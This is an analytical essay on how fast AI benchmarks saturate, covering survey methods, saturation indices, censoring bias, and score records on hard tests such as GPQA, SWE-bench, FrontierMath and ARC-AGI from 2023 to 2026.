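This fits what happened on ImageNet after 2012 and suggests one reason progress comes in bursts. Once a new method works, many groups adopt it at the same time and spend a few years refining it. The study covers only benchmarks that were already popular, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues say their results don't extend beyond these, so it can't show that AI generally advances this way. A European Commission summary, AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), warns that very quick progress on a benchmark may mean that researchers have fitted their systems too closely to the test.

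### From specialised systems to general models

The older records are good evidence of progress on single tasks. The error rate on the same photographs fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, so systems became much better at sorting photographs of that kind, even though they later did somewhat worse on a re-created version of the test.

These records are poor evidence of broader AI capabilities, because researchers built each system for one task. Lc0, for example, can't transcribe a telephone call. Even a small change in the task can greatly affect the error rate. A later version of the Microsoft speech paper reports an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard but 11.0% on calls between friends and relatives, where the human error rate was also about twice as high. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first ImageNet error rate below that of a trained human, but cautioned that this did not show machines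 were better at recognising objects in general. Many of the human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog.

Methods did carry over from one task to another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that researchers adopted two now-standard training techniques, dropout and batch normalization, because they worked well on ImageNet. Microsoft's speech system used two network designs that came from image recognition. But its developers had to retrain those networks on speech, so a gain on ImageNet suggested, at most, what might soon be possible on other tasks.

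Language models reduced the need for test-specific training in two steps. SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and is scored by the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. Its first baseline system scored 51%. In 2018 Google's BERT scored 93%, against about 91% for people. Google had trained BERT on a large amount of general text, then adapted it to SQuAD with a relatively short second round of training. The same starting model, adapted separately to each test, also set records on other language tests. In 2020 GPT-3 answered questions in all 57 subjects of MMLU without separate training for any of them.

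In the older records, each point is a different specialised system, and a rising line shows that people have become better at building systems for that task. With general models, each point is one model that researchers also test on dozens of other benchmarks, so they can check whether a higher score in mathematics comes with higher scores in law or programming. Composite indices depend on testing the same model on many benchmarks, since a single number for a chess program and a speech recogniser would make no sense.

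The newer scores are also harder to interpret because the systems' training data is less controlled. ImageNet contestants received the same training images, and from 2014 the organisers ranked systems that used outside data separately. A better result in the main ranking therefore came from a better method or more computing power. General models learn from huge collections of text that differ between developers and may include the test itself. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory calls for keeping them locked away.

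If the developer of a general model adds a lot of training in mathematics, the model's mathematics score may rise with little change elsewhere, much as in the older records. A higher score on a supposedly broad test may also reflect a narrow gain. Baack and colleagues found that many benchmarks whose designers claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly mostly test science and mathematics. To tell a general gain from a narrow one, researchers have to compare the same models across many different tests.

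## Surveys of many benchmarks and how long each stays useful

Speech researchers worked on Switchboard for more than 20 years before a system matched professional transcribers. Newer benchmarks stay useful for far less time, and many people in the field say that each generation stops being useful sooner than the last. If benchmark lifetimes are still shrinking, that would be a sign that AI progress is speeding up.

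### Years to human level

The best-known source for the claim is a chart that Douwe Kiela and colleagues published in 2021 in *Dynabench*. They wrote that machine learning models used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance but take only a few years on newer datasets. Their most striking example was GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. Its designers thought the methods of the time could not solve it, but it saturated within a year.

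In 2023, Kiela and three co-authors added newer language benchmarks in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*. The combined data cover 12 benchmarks and run from 1998 to 2023, and Our World in Data republishes them in *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024). To plot the benchmarks on one axis, Kiela and colleagues convert each score X to (X − H)/|B − H|, where H is the human score and B is the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On SQuAD, where the best baseline was 51% and the human score was 91%, a model that scores 71% gets −0.5.

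The shape of each line therefore depends on the first baseline. If SQuAD's first baseline had been a very weak system that scored 11%, the same 71% would be plotted as −0.25, and the model would seem to have come three quarters of the way to human level instead of half. The date when a line crosses zero doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is the more useful part of the chart.

The 2023 extension gives little support to the idea that benchmark lifetimes keep shrinking. Contextual AI describes the newer curves as slightly less steep than the older ones, partly because designers had responded to GLUE with much harder tests. Researchers had also begun to test models with few or no worked examples, instead of training them for each test. The post does say that SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, saturated even faster than GLUE. But Esposito and Zhang cite eighteen months for models to pass human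 level on SuperGLUE, which would make it slower than GLUE.

AI researcher Reshmi Ghosh gives, on a personal blog, the approximate time AI took to reach human level on each of eight benchmarks. The table lists the benchmarks in order of release.

| Benchmark | Released | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 14 |
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 3 |
| SQuAD | 2016 | 2 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 1.2 |
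| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 4 |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 2 |
| GPQA | 2023 | 1 |

Nearly all of the fall in benchmark lifetimes is between MNIST and the later benchmarks. The three language tests from 2016 to 2019 lasted 1.6 years on average, and the three tests from 2020 to 2023 lasted 2.3. There is no sign here that lifetimes got shorter after MNIST, though six benchmarks are too few to conclude that they got longer.

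The individual figures are also less certain than they look. A system first beat a trained human on ImageNet in 2015, five years after the first contest in 2010, so Ghosh's three years probably start with AlexNet in 2012. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) starts from much older work on classifying images. By that measure, computers took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and another three to match a trained one. Image classification therefore took three, five or more than 17 years, depending on the starting date and the human used for comparison.

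People disagree about GPQA for a similar reason. Ghosh's figure of one year is the time to human level. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in its 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA only really saturated about two years after its release. He was speaking just after the host suggested that most benchmarks now last only months. The highlights of Stanford HAI's 2026 report describe tests that saturate in months, while the main text says that harder tests often stay useful for only a few years. The example in the highlights is a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which is fast progress but isn't saturation.

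Burnham also points out that benchmarks tend to saturate in groups. Many easier language tests saturated around the time of GPT-4, several mathematics tests when reasoning models arrived, and other tests when coding agents began to work well. How long a benchmark lasts therefore depends a good deal on whether its designers happened to release it just before one of these jumps in capability. Eight benchmarks that saturated in a few clusters are weaker evidence of a trend than eight that saturated independently.

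The old benchmarks are also a biased sample, because people still remember MNIST and Switchboard partly for how long they lasted. If researchers in the 1990s solved some other test within a year and forgot about it, it would be missing from the chart, and past progress would look slower than it was. The obvious remedy is to look at far more benchmarks, including obscure ones.

### Thousands of benchmarks, few results

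Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers with Code. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more different dates. The records for the other half cover too few dates to show how long those benchmarks stayed useful.

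To compare the shapes of the curves, Ott and colleagues kept only those with at least five record scores over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (some have more than one metric), about 17% of the benchmarks they started with. They used a self-organising map, a kind of neural network that places similar curves close together, and found three groups. In the largest, with 460 curves, scores rose fairly steadily. Another 378 curves came close to their highest value early and then flattened. The remaining 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump.

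About 35% of the curves flattened early, but steady growth was more common. Many of the flat curves may not belong to worn-out benchmarks. Ott and colleagues name three possible causes of a plateau: the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. The shape of the curve can't distinguish these causes because the "ceiling" in this analysis is the highest reported score, so a benchmark stuck at 60% looks the same as one stuck at 98%.

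Researchers may well have lost interest in some benchmarks, since most get little attention. Among the language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

Ott and colleagues' measure of single steps has the same limit. They divide each improvement by the total improvement from the first record to the last. If the record goes from 60% to 70%, then 72%, then 80%, the steps count as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The steps always add up to 1, however much room for improvement is left on the test. This is a sensible way to find bursts of progress across very different metrics, but it can't show how close a benchmark is to the end of its useful life.

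Surveys that publish only some of the benchmarks they analyse can omit those where scores have stopped improving. In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a Stanford HAI interview about the 2022 results, the AI Index team said it had analysed about 50 benchmarks and reported just over 20. It left some out because they had barely moved. Accuracy on ImageNet, for example, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the next year. Readers who judge the field from the published charts see too few plateaus and so overestimate recent progress.

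Ott and colleagues' data end in mid-2022, so their groups are provisional. A curve that was flat then may have jumped since, which would move it from the early plateaus to the late bursts. They also warn that the cutoff probably accounts for part of the high number of apparently abandoned benchmarks in 2021. Most importantly, they grouped the curves by shape, not release date, so the three groups don't show whether newer benchmarks flatten sooner.

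### A snapshot of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues come closer to that question. They went through 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025, kept the text benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others to fill gaps. For each of the resulting 60 benchmarks they calculated a saturation index from the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m], and S = exp(−R²).

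R is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. When the gap is small compared with its standard error, R is close to zero and S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if S is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. By these thresholds, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, including 14 that are very highly saturated.

The unusual part is m, the effective number of questions, which by default is the square root of the actual number, n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because tests range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions, and using n itself would give the largest tests such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

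Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 1,000 questions. Then m is about 32, the standard error is √(0.1636/32), or about 7.2 points, and R is 2/7.2, or 0.28. S is then 0.93, which indicates very high saturation. If all 1,000 questions count, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, R rises to 1.56 and S drops to 0.09. The table shows some variations.

| Best and fifth-best score | Questions | Effective number m | Standard error of the gap | S |
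|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 1,000 | 32 | 7.2 points | 0.93 |
| 92% and 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 0.09 |
| 92% and 90% | 10,000 | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.78 |
| 92% and 88% | 1,000 | 32 | 7.5 points | 0.75 |
| 10% and 8% | 1,000 | 32 | 7.2 points | 0.93 |

The choice of m strongly affects which category a benchmark falls into. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the headline figure of 29.

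That figure may also be too high. On a 1,000-question test where the first model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%, the 4-point gap is well above the 2.6 points needed to rule out chance, so the test still separates the two models. Yet its index score is 0.75, which puts it in the highly saturated group. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in AI evaluation, points out that even a benchmark that can't rank the leaders can still separate strong models from weak ones.

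The index S measures how tightly the leading models' scores cluster, regardless of how close they are to a perfect score, so scores of 10% and 8% give the same S as 92% and 90%. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation does require scores near the ceiling, but they use the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model always meets that requirement. In a 2026 presentation of the study, they give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation, which ended when a new kind of model appeared. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates clustering at low scores from clustering near the ceiling by plotting the index against each benchmark's top score. It uses Akhtar and colleagues' data on coding, mathematics and question answering and adds seven writing benchmarks.

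The index was high for 42.9% of the benchmarks under two years old and for 54.5% of those over five. This difference of about 12 points isn't statistically significant. The 60 benchmarks are split into three age groups of about 20 each, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 16 points. *EvalSafetyGap* calls the result suggestive and says it isn't evidence of a law of benchmark ageing.

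Surprisingly many of the young benchmarks are already saturated. Suppose the older benchmarks average seven years old and the younger ones one year, and a benchmark has the same chance of saturating in every year of its life. If 54.5% saturate within seven years, only about 11% should do so in the first. The actual share is almost four times as high, as one would expect if newer benchmarks saturate faster.

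Scores may also bunch together because the leading developers' models have become closer in performance. Stanford HAI found that the top four developers' best models were about 97 points apart on Arena in its 2025 report and fewer than 25 points apart in March 2026. When the best models are nearly equal, their scores are close on every test, including tests with plenty of room left for improvement. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that many leaderboards are out of date. If nobody has run the current models on an old benchmark, its top five may be a mix of older systems with widely spread scores, and the benchmark will look less saturated than it is.

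The choice of benchmarks has the opposite effect. A test that saturated within a few months would rarely have appeared in five developers' reports, so the sample leaves out many of the shortest-lived benchmarks.

### Which designs last longer

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that make a benchmark last, and found that larger test sets are associated with less saturation. Part of this association comes from the formula for S. In the table, raising the number of questions from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers S from 0.93 to 0.78 even though the scores are the same. A larger test can detect smaller differences, but the correlation isn't independent evidence of that.

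They found no sign that keeping the test questions private helps, and their presentation lists the benefit of private test sets as a myth. Calling it a myth is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. About 48% of all the benchmarks were highly saturated, so chance alone would leave all four private ones below that level about 7% of the time. Even that result would not have met the usual standard of statistical significance. Also, test questions are kept private to keep them out of training data, and this can't stop models from becoming good at the task.

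Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This is more plausible as a real effect, since experts can write harder questions, but crowdsourced tests also tended to be older. Age explains most of the apparent advantage of multilingual tests, which averaged 33 months old, compared with 49 months for English-only tests. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

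All of this comes from one snapshot per benchmark, so if a six-year-old test is saturated today, the data doesn't show whether it saturated after one year or five.

### Benchmarks that have not saturated yet

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the official results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 52 benchmarks, mostly tests of reasoning. It counted a benchmark as saturated once a model from any of the three developers scored 80%. By August 2025, 27 benchmarks had reached that mark and 25 had not. Of the unsaturated benchmarks, 15 were from 2025, 8 were from 2024, and the other 2 were older video tests.

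Models had passed at most 73% of the pre-2025 benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's survey, which doesn't quite support their conclusion that models have passed nearly all of them. Ten of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks were released before 2025, so even if all 27 saturated ones were too, models had passed at most 27 of 37.

The more basic difficulty is that recent benchmarks have had the least time to saturate, so most unsaturated benchmarks will be recent no matter how long benchmarks last. If a benchmark is still unsaturated after 18 months, we know only that its lifetime is longer than 18 months, which statisticians call right-censoring.

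An invented example shows how censoring can create a false trend. Researchers release four benchmarks at the start of each of the years 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2025. The four benchmarks in each group last one, two, four and six years, so lifetimes don't change from group to group. Someone then surveys the benchmarks in mid-2026.

| Released | Saturated by mid-2026 | Not yet saturated | Average lifetime of the saturated ones |
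|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 years |
| 2021 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 years |
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 years |
| 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 year |

The average lifetime seems to fall by more than two thirds because the survey can count a recent benchmark only if it saturated quickly. Three of the six unsaturated benchmarks are from 2025 and two are from 2023, which looks much like the pattern Deveci and Ataman found.

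Ghosh's list has this bias because it includes only benchmarks on which models have reached human level. A test from 2023 can appear in 2024 if models take one year to reach that level, but not until 2029 if they take six. MNIST is old enough to be on the list even though models took 14 years.

One solution is to compare benchmarks at the same age. In the example, one benchmark in four saturates within 18 months of release in every group, so the false trend disappears. Another is to use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each benchmark for as long as it was observed, and in the example it gives the true share still unsaturated at each age. All 16 benchmarks reached the age of one, and four saturated at that age, which leaves 75% unsaturated. Nine unsaturated benchmarks were observed to the age of two,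 and three of them saturated then, which leaves 75% × 6/9, or 50%. Two of the four observed to the age of four saturated then, which leaves 25%.

None of the surveys by Ott, Akhtar or Deveci and their colleagues estimates benchmark lifetimes with the Kaplan–Meier method. Doing so would require each benchmark's release date, the date it saturated under one fixed definition, and the last date on which somebody tested the leading models on it. Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it. If saturation is defined as a score of 80%, a test dropped at 78% is never recorded as saturated. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that dropped benchmarks would have lasted as long as those still in use, but these were about to saturate, so the estimated lifetimes would be too long.

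Even a real fall in lifetimes could have causes other than faster progress in AI. Lifetimes are usually measured from release, but models keep improving while designers are still writing the tasks. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI says that models could already do many of the early tasks for MirrorCode, a coding benchmark he was developing, before its release. If benchmarks take longer to build as the tasks get harder, more of their useful life will pass before release, and measured lifetimes will shrink even if models improve at a constant rate.

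## How fast deliberately hard benchmarks fell between 2023 and 2026

Epoch AI's trouble with MirrorCode is common among people who build tests at the limit of what models can do. Since 2023, several groups have tried to stay ahead of the models by building benchmarks that the best ones at the time almost completely failed. Models have since passed 80% on most of these benchmarks, usually within about two years. On one test from March 2026, the best score rose from under 1% to 63% in just over five months.

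### How designers made the tasks hard

Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in November 2023. They measured its difficulty by testing it on people. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists in the same field tried to answer each one. Skilled people from other fields also tried, and got only 34% right despite spending more than half an hour on an average question with free use of the web. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

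In October 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problem reports from Python projects. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed 2% of the problems. The tasks were hard because the projects were large, and a model had to find the right few lines among thousands of files. SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024, after software developers had screened the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

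OSWorld (April 2024) tests whether a model can operate a computer. Each of its 369 tasks starts on a virtual machine with ordinary programs such as a browser and a spreadsheet. The model works from the screen using a mouse and keyboard, and a script then checks whether the machine ended up in the right state. People completed 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12%.

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write new, unpublished problems whose answers a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. Tiers 1 to 3, released in November 2024, range from hard undergraduate problems to early research. Tier 4 followed in July 2025 with about 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as small research projects.

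Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, drew questions on more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. As with Adversarial NLI, this filtering lowered the first scores.

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first in 2019. Each task gives a system a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complicated rules, and it includes only tasks that at least two people had solved.

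ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games. A system gets a 64-by-64 grid and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people playing for the first time. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it.

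### The record

The table gives the month in which the best score passed each mark. Its most recent figures come mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and R&D World's (2026) collection of developers' results.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Passed 25% | Passed 50% | Passed 80% | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | at release | Mar 2024 | Dec 2024 | 96.0% (Sept 2026) |
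| SWE-bench, full set | Oct 2023 | 2% | late 2024 | – | – | replaced by Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33% | at release | late 2024 | Nov 2025 | 95.5% (June 2026) |
| OSWorld | Apr 2024 | 12% | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | by June 2026 | 85.4% (June 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | under 2% | Dec 2024 | Mar 2026 | – | at least 50% (Mar 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | under 10% | Jan 2026 | by June 2026 | June 2026 | 97.6% (Sept 2026) |
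| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 9% | Feb 2025, with tools | early 2026, with tools | not yet | 65.0% with tools (Sept 2026), 59.0% without (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest) | 2023 | 2024 | Dec 2024 | 98.5% (Nov 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 5% | Sept 2025 | Dec 2025 | Feb 2026 | 95.8% (Nov 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Mar 2026 | 0.5% | July 2026 | Sept 2026 | by Dec 2026 | 81.2% (Dec 2026) |

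Some of these jumps come partly from changes to the tests. With the best scaffold available in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33% of the Verified version. The OSWorld scores since mid-2025 also come from a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The 95.5% score on SWE-benchVerified is well above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit of faulty tasks, so the last part of that gain is weak evidence of better programming.

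The date when scores on FrontierMath's first three tiers passed 25% depends on who ran the test. OpenAI announced a score of 25% for its unreleased model o3 in December 2024, using a lot of compute. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, and independent runs reached 25% only in the second half of 2025. The 50% in the table is also an old score, and OpenAI's September 2026 results include Tier 4 but not the easier tiers.

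The record on Tier 4 rose by 57 points in five months, from 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 to 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. Part of that rise may come from a revision of the test, since OpenAI lists the same 88% under "v2". AI Catalog describes a larger leap of more than 78 points within months because it compares Claude Fable 5 with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored under 10%. The test has about 50 problems, so each one is worth roughly two points.

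Safety measures can now lower a score too. Claude Fable 5 declines some questions in biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the company Vals AI, the model scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and about 56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are correct, but only the first is a good measure of how well the models know science.

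The ARC-AGI series is the closest thing to a repeated experiment, because the same organisation keeps building tests on the same principle. The best score took five years to pass 80% on the first version and eleven months on the second. On the third, it took just over five months in the most favourable setup and at most nine months in the standard one. Some of this acceleration is surely real, but few people worked on ARC-AGI-1 in its early years. ARC Prize noted that by the end of 2025 all four major American developers were reporting ARC-AGI results when they released models. Models were also already strong when the later versions came out.

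### What designers and experts expected

Before FrontierMath's release, Epoch AI showed some of its hardest problems to prominent mathematicians. Terence Tao thought AI would take at least several years to solve them. The 25% that o3 scored a few weeks later did not refute his prediction, because about a quarter of the problems were in the easiest tier. The results on Tier 4, which Epoch AI wrote to be harder than the earlier tiers, come much closer to refuting it. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of that tier 22 months after Epoch AI published Tao's comment.

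Humanity's Last Exam made a more accurate forecast. In January 2025, when the best score was 9%, it said that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Models with web search and other tools reached that level around the turn of the year, and models without tools did so a few months later, so the forecast was if anything slightly too fast. Scores have since risen more slowly than the forecast might suggest, and the record was still 65% in September 2026.

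Chollet's expectation for ARC-AGI-2 also held at first. In December 2024, after o3 had done well on ARC-AGI-1, he suggested that o3 might score below 30% on the new version even with a great deal of computing. The released o3 scored below 10%. But predicting one model's score is much easier than predicting how long a test will stay hard, and the top score on ARC-AGI-2 was above 80% fourteen months after his prediction.

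On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, in its best setup, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had built the test around this measure and had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, because learning by trial and error wastes moves. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to all-or-nothing. Once a frontier model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

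These are a few remarks by people who were mostly trying to describe a test, and formal forecasting contests are better evidence of how well anyone can predict scores. But on both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, the experts whose predictions were wrong had identified a real weakness of current models and assumed it would be slow to fix.

### What made the scores move

Reasoning models account for the first large jump on several of these tests. GPT-4o scored 54% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024, o1 scored 78% in September, and o3 scored 88% in December. The difference was larger on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o solved about 5% of the tasks and the preview version of o3 solved 76%, even at the cheaper of two settings.

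Scaffolds helped most on tasks where a model has to act. In an early test on SWE-bench, GPT-4 read files chosen by a search program, wrote each repair in one go, and solved 1.3% of the tasks. In April 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 commands for searching, editing and running the code, in a scaffold called SWE-agent, and it solved 12.5%. Tools make less difference on exam questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.4% to 52.2%, and that of the stronger Claude Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%.

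The most striking case is ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 under ARC Prize's standard setup. Between moves, that setup keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

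ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard setup and developers' own settings. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The choice of settings can also change which model ranks higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.7% with developers' settings, but Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard setup. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while results with developers' settings are closer to what customers get, because customers normally use the provider's own memory features.

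Zeng and colleagues went further with a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 1.5% in ARC Prize's own test, reached 99% with Schema and some help from Fable 5. The difference exaggerates the scaffold's effect because the 99% is for the public games, which anyone can study in advance. Zeng and colleagues also used Fable 5, the stronger model, to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

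The official ARC-AGI-3 scores were not all measured with the same prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced a new prompt that invites models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. All six had scored close to zero, so the change can't explain much of the later rise, but it makes the start of the curve less reliable.

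More computation per answer also raises scores. The preview of o3 went from 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI-1 when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task in Artificial Analysis' test suite, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The gains usually shrink, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes curves that level off as models reason for longer.

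Developers also train for the skills that prominent benchmarks test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on most of the public practice tasks for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI also mentions targeted training for professional environments on its GPT-6 Astra page. On AutomationBench, one of the tests of professional work on that page, Astra scored 41.4%, against 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. If the training made the model better at office work in general, the gain is real. But a narrow system can sometimes do surprisingly well on a test meant to measure general ability. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of GPT-3, was trained from scratch and scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. No frontier model had reached that score before the autumn of 2025.

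Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these causes contributed, since a new model usually comes with new training, a better scaffold and a larger computing budget. The experiments on ARC-AGI-3 are useful because they change the setup but keep the model the same.

### What an ARC-AGI score costs

ARC Prize publishes the cost of a run next to its score, since runs with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. The table gives some of the best-documented examples.

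| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | o3, preview version | 88% | about $4,500 (estimate) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Nov 2025 | contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Dec 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
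| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% | about $475 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% | about $340 |

The score on ARC-AGI-1 rose by less than three points in a year, so a chart of scores shows little progress, but the cost fell by a factor of nearly 400. On ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, systems with higher scores also cost more. The startup Poetiq's record-setting system cost 150 times as much per task as the contest's winning entry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winner's cost as 20 cents per task.

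By the end of 2026, the contest winners scored almost as high as the frontier models. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier, according to Faisal. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so this gain did not depend on using the newest commercial models during the test.

The cost per game for ARC-AGI-3 is the cost of a whole run divided by the 55 games in the test. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a human player who completed the game.

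In the standard setup, Astra cost less to run with more reasoning. It scored 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting, and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off. The cost probably fell because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves. With OpenAI's settings, the reasoning level hardly affected the score, which was between 96.7% and 99.9% in all six runs.

### Hard tests that still separate the best models

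GPQA Diamond no longer separates the top models. The six models in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0%. With 198 questions, two models at those levels need to differ by about 4.6 points to rule out chance, so even the 3.4-point gap between first and last could be due to chance. On ARC-AGI-1, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share the top score of 98.5%.

Humanity's Last Exam still separates Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.0% with tools, from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.2%. On 2,500 questions, that gap is far too large to be luck, though the two companies' tools may differ. The exam is unusual among tests with room left for improvement because its questions are short, while most of the others involve long tasks. It may still have room partly because so many of its answers are disputed, in which case models have less room to improve than their scores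 suggest.

The clearest differences are on tests that require many steps in real software. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks through a command line, scores in the September comparison ranged from 19.1% to 57.9%. Scores on AutomationBench ranged from 17.4% to 41.4%. Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 36% of the tasks, while a model that gets 99% right completes about 61%. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that these scores could also rise quickly.

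However, a benchmark can have room left and still fail to separate the top models. On the main version of FrontierCode, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to add to a real project, three models from two companies scored between 53.3% and 53.5%. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation. It may already be ending, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56% on FrontierCode in October and Gemini 4 Carbon 51%.

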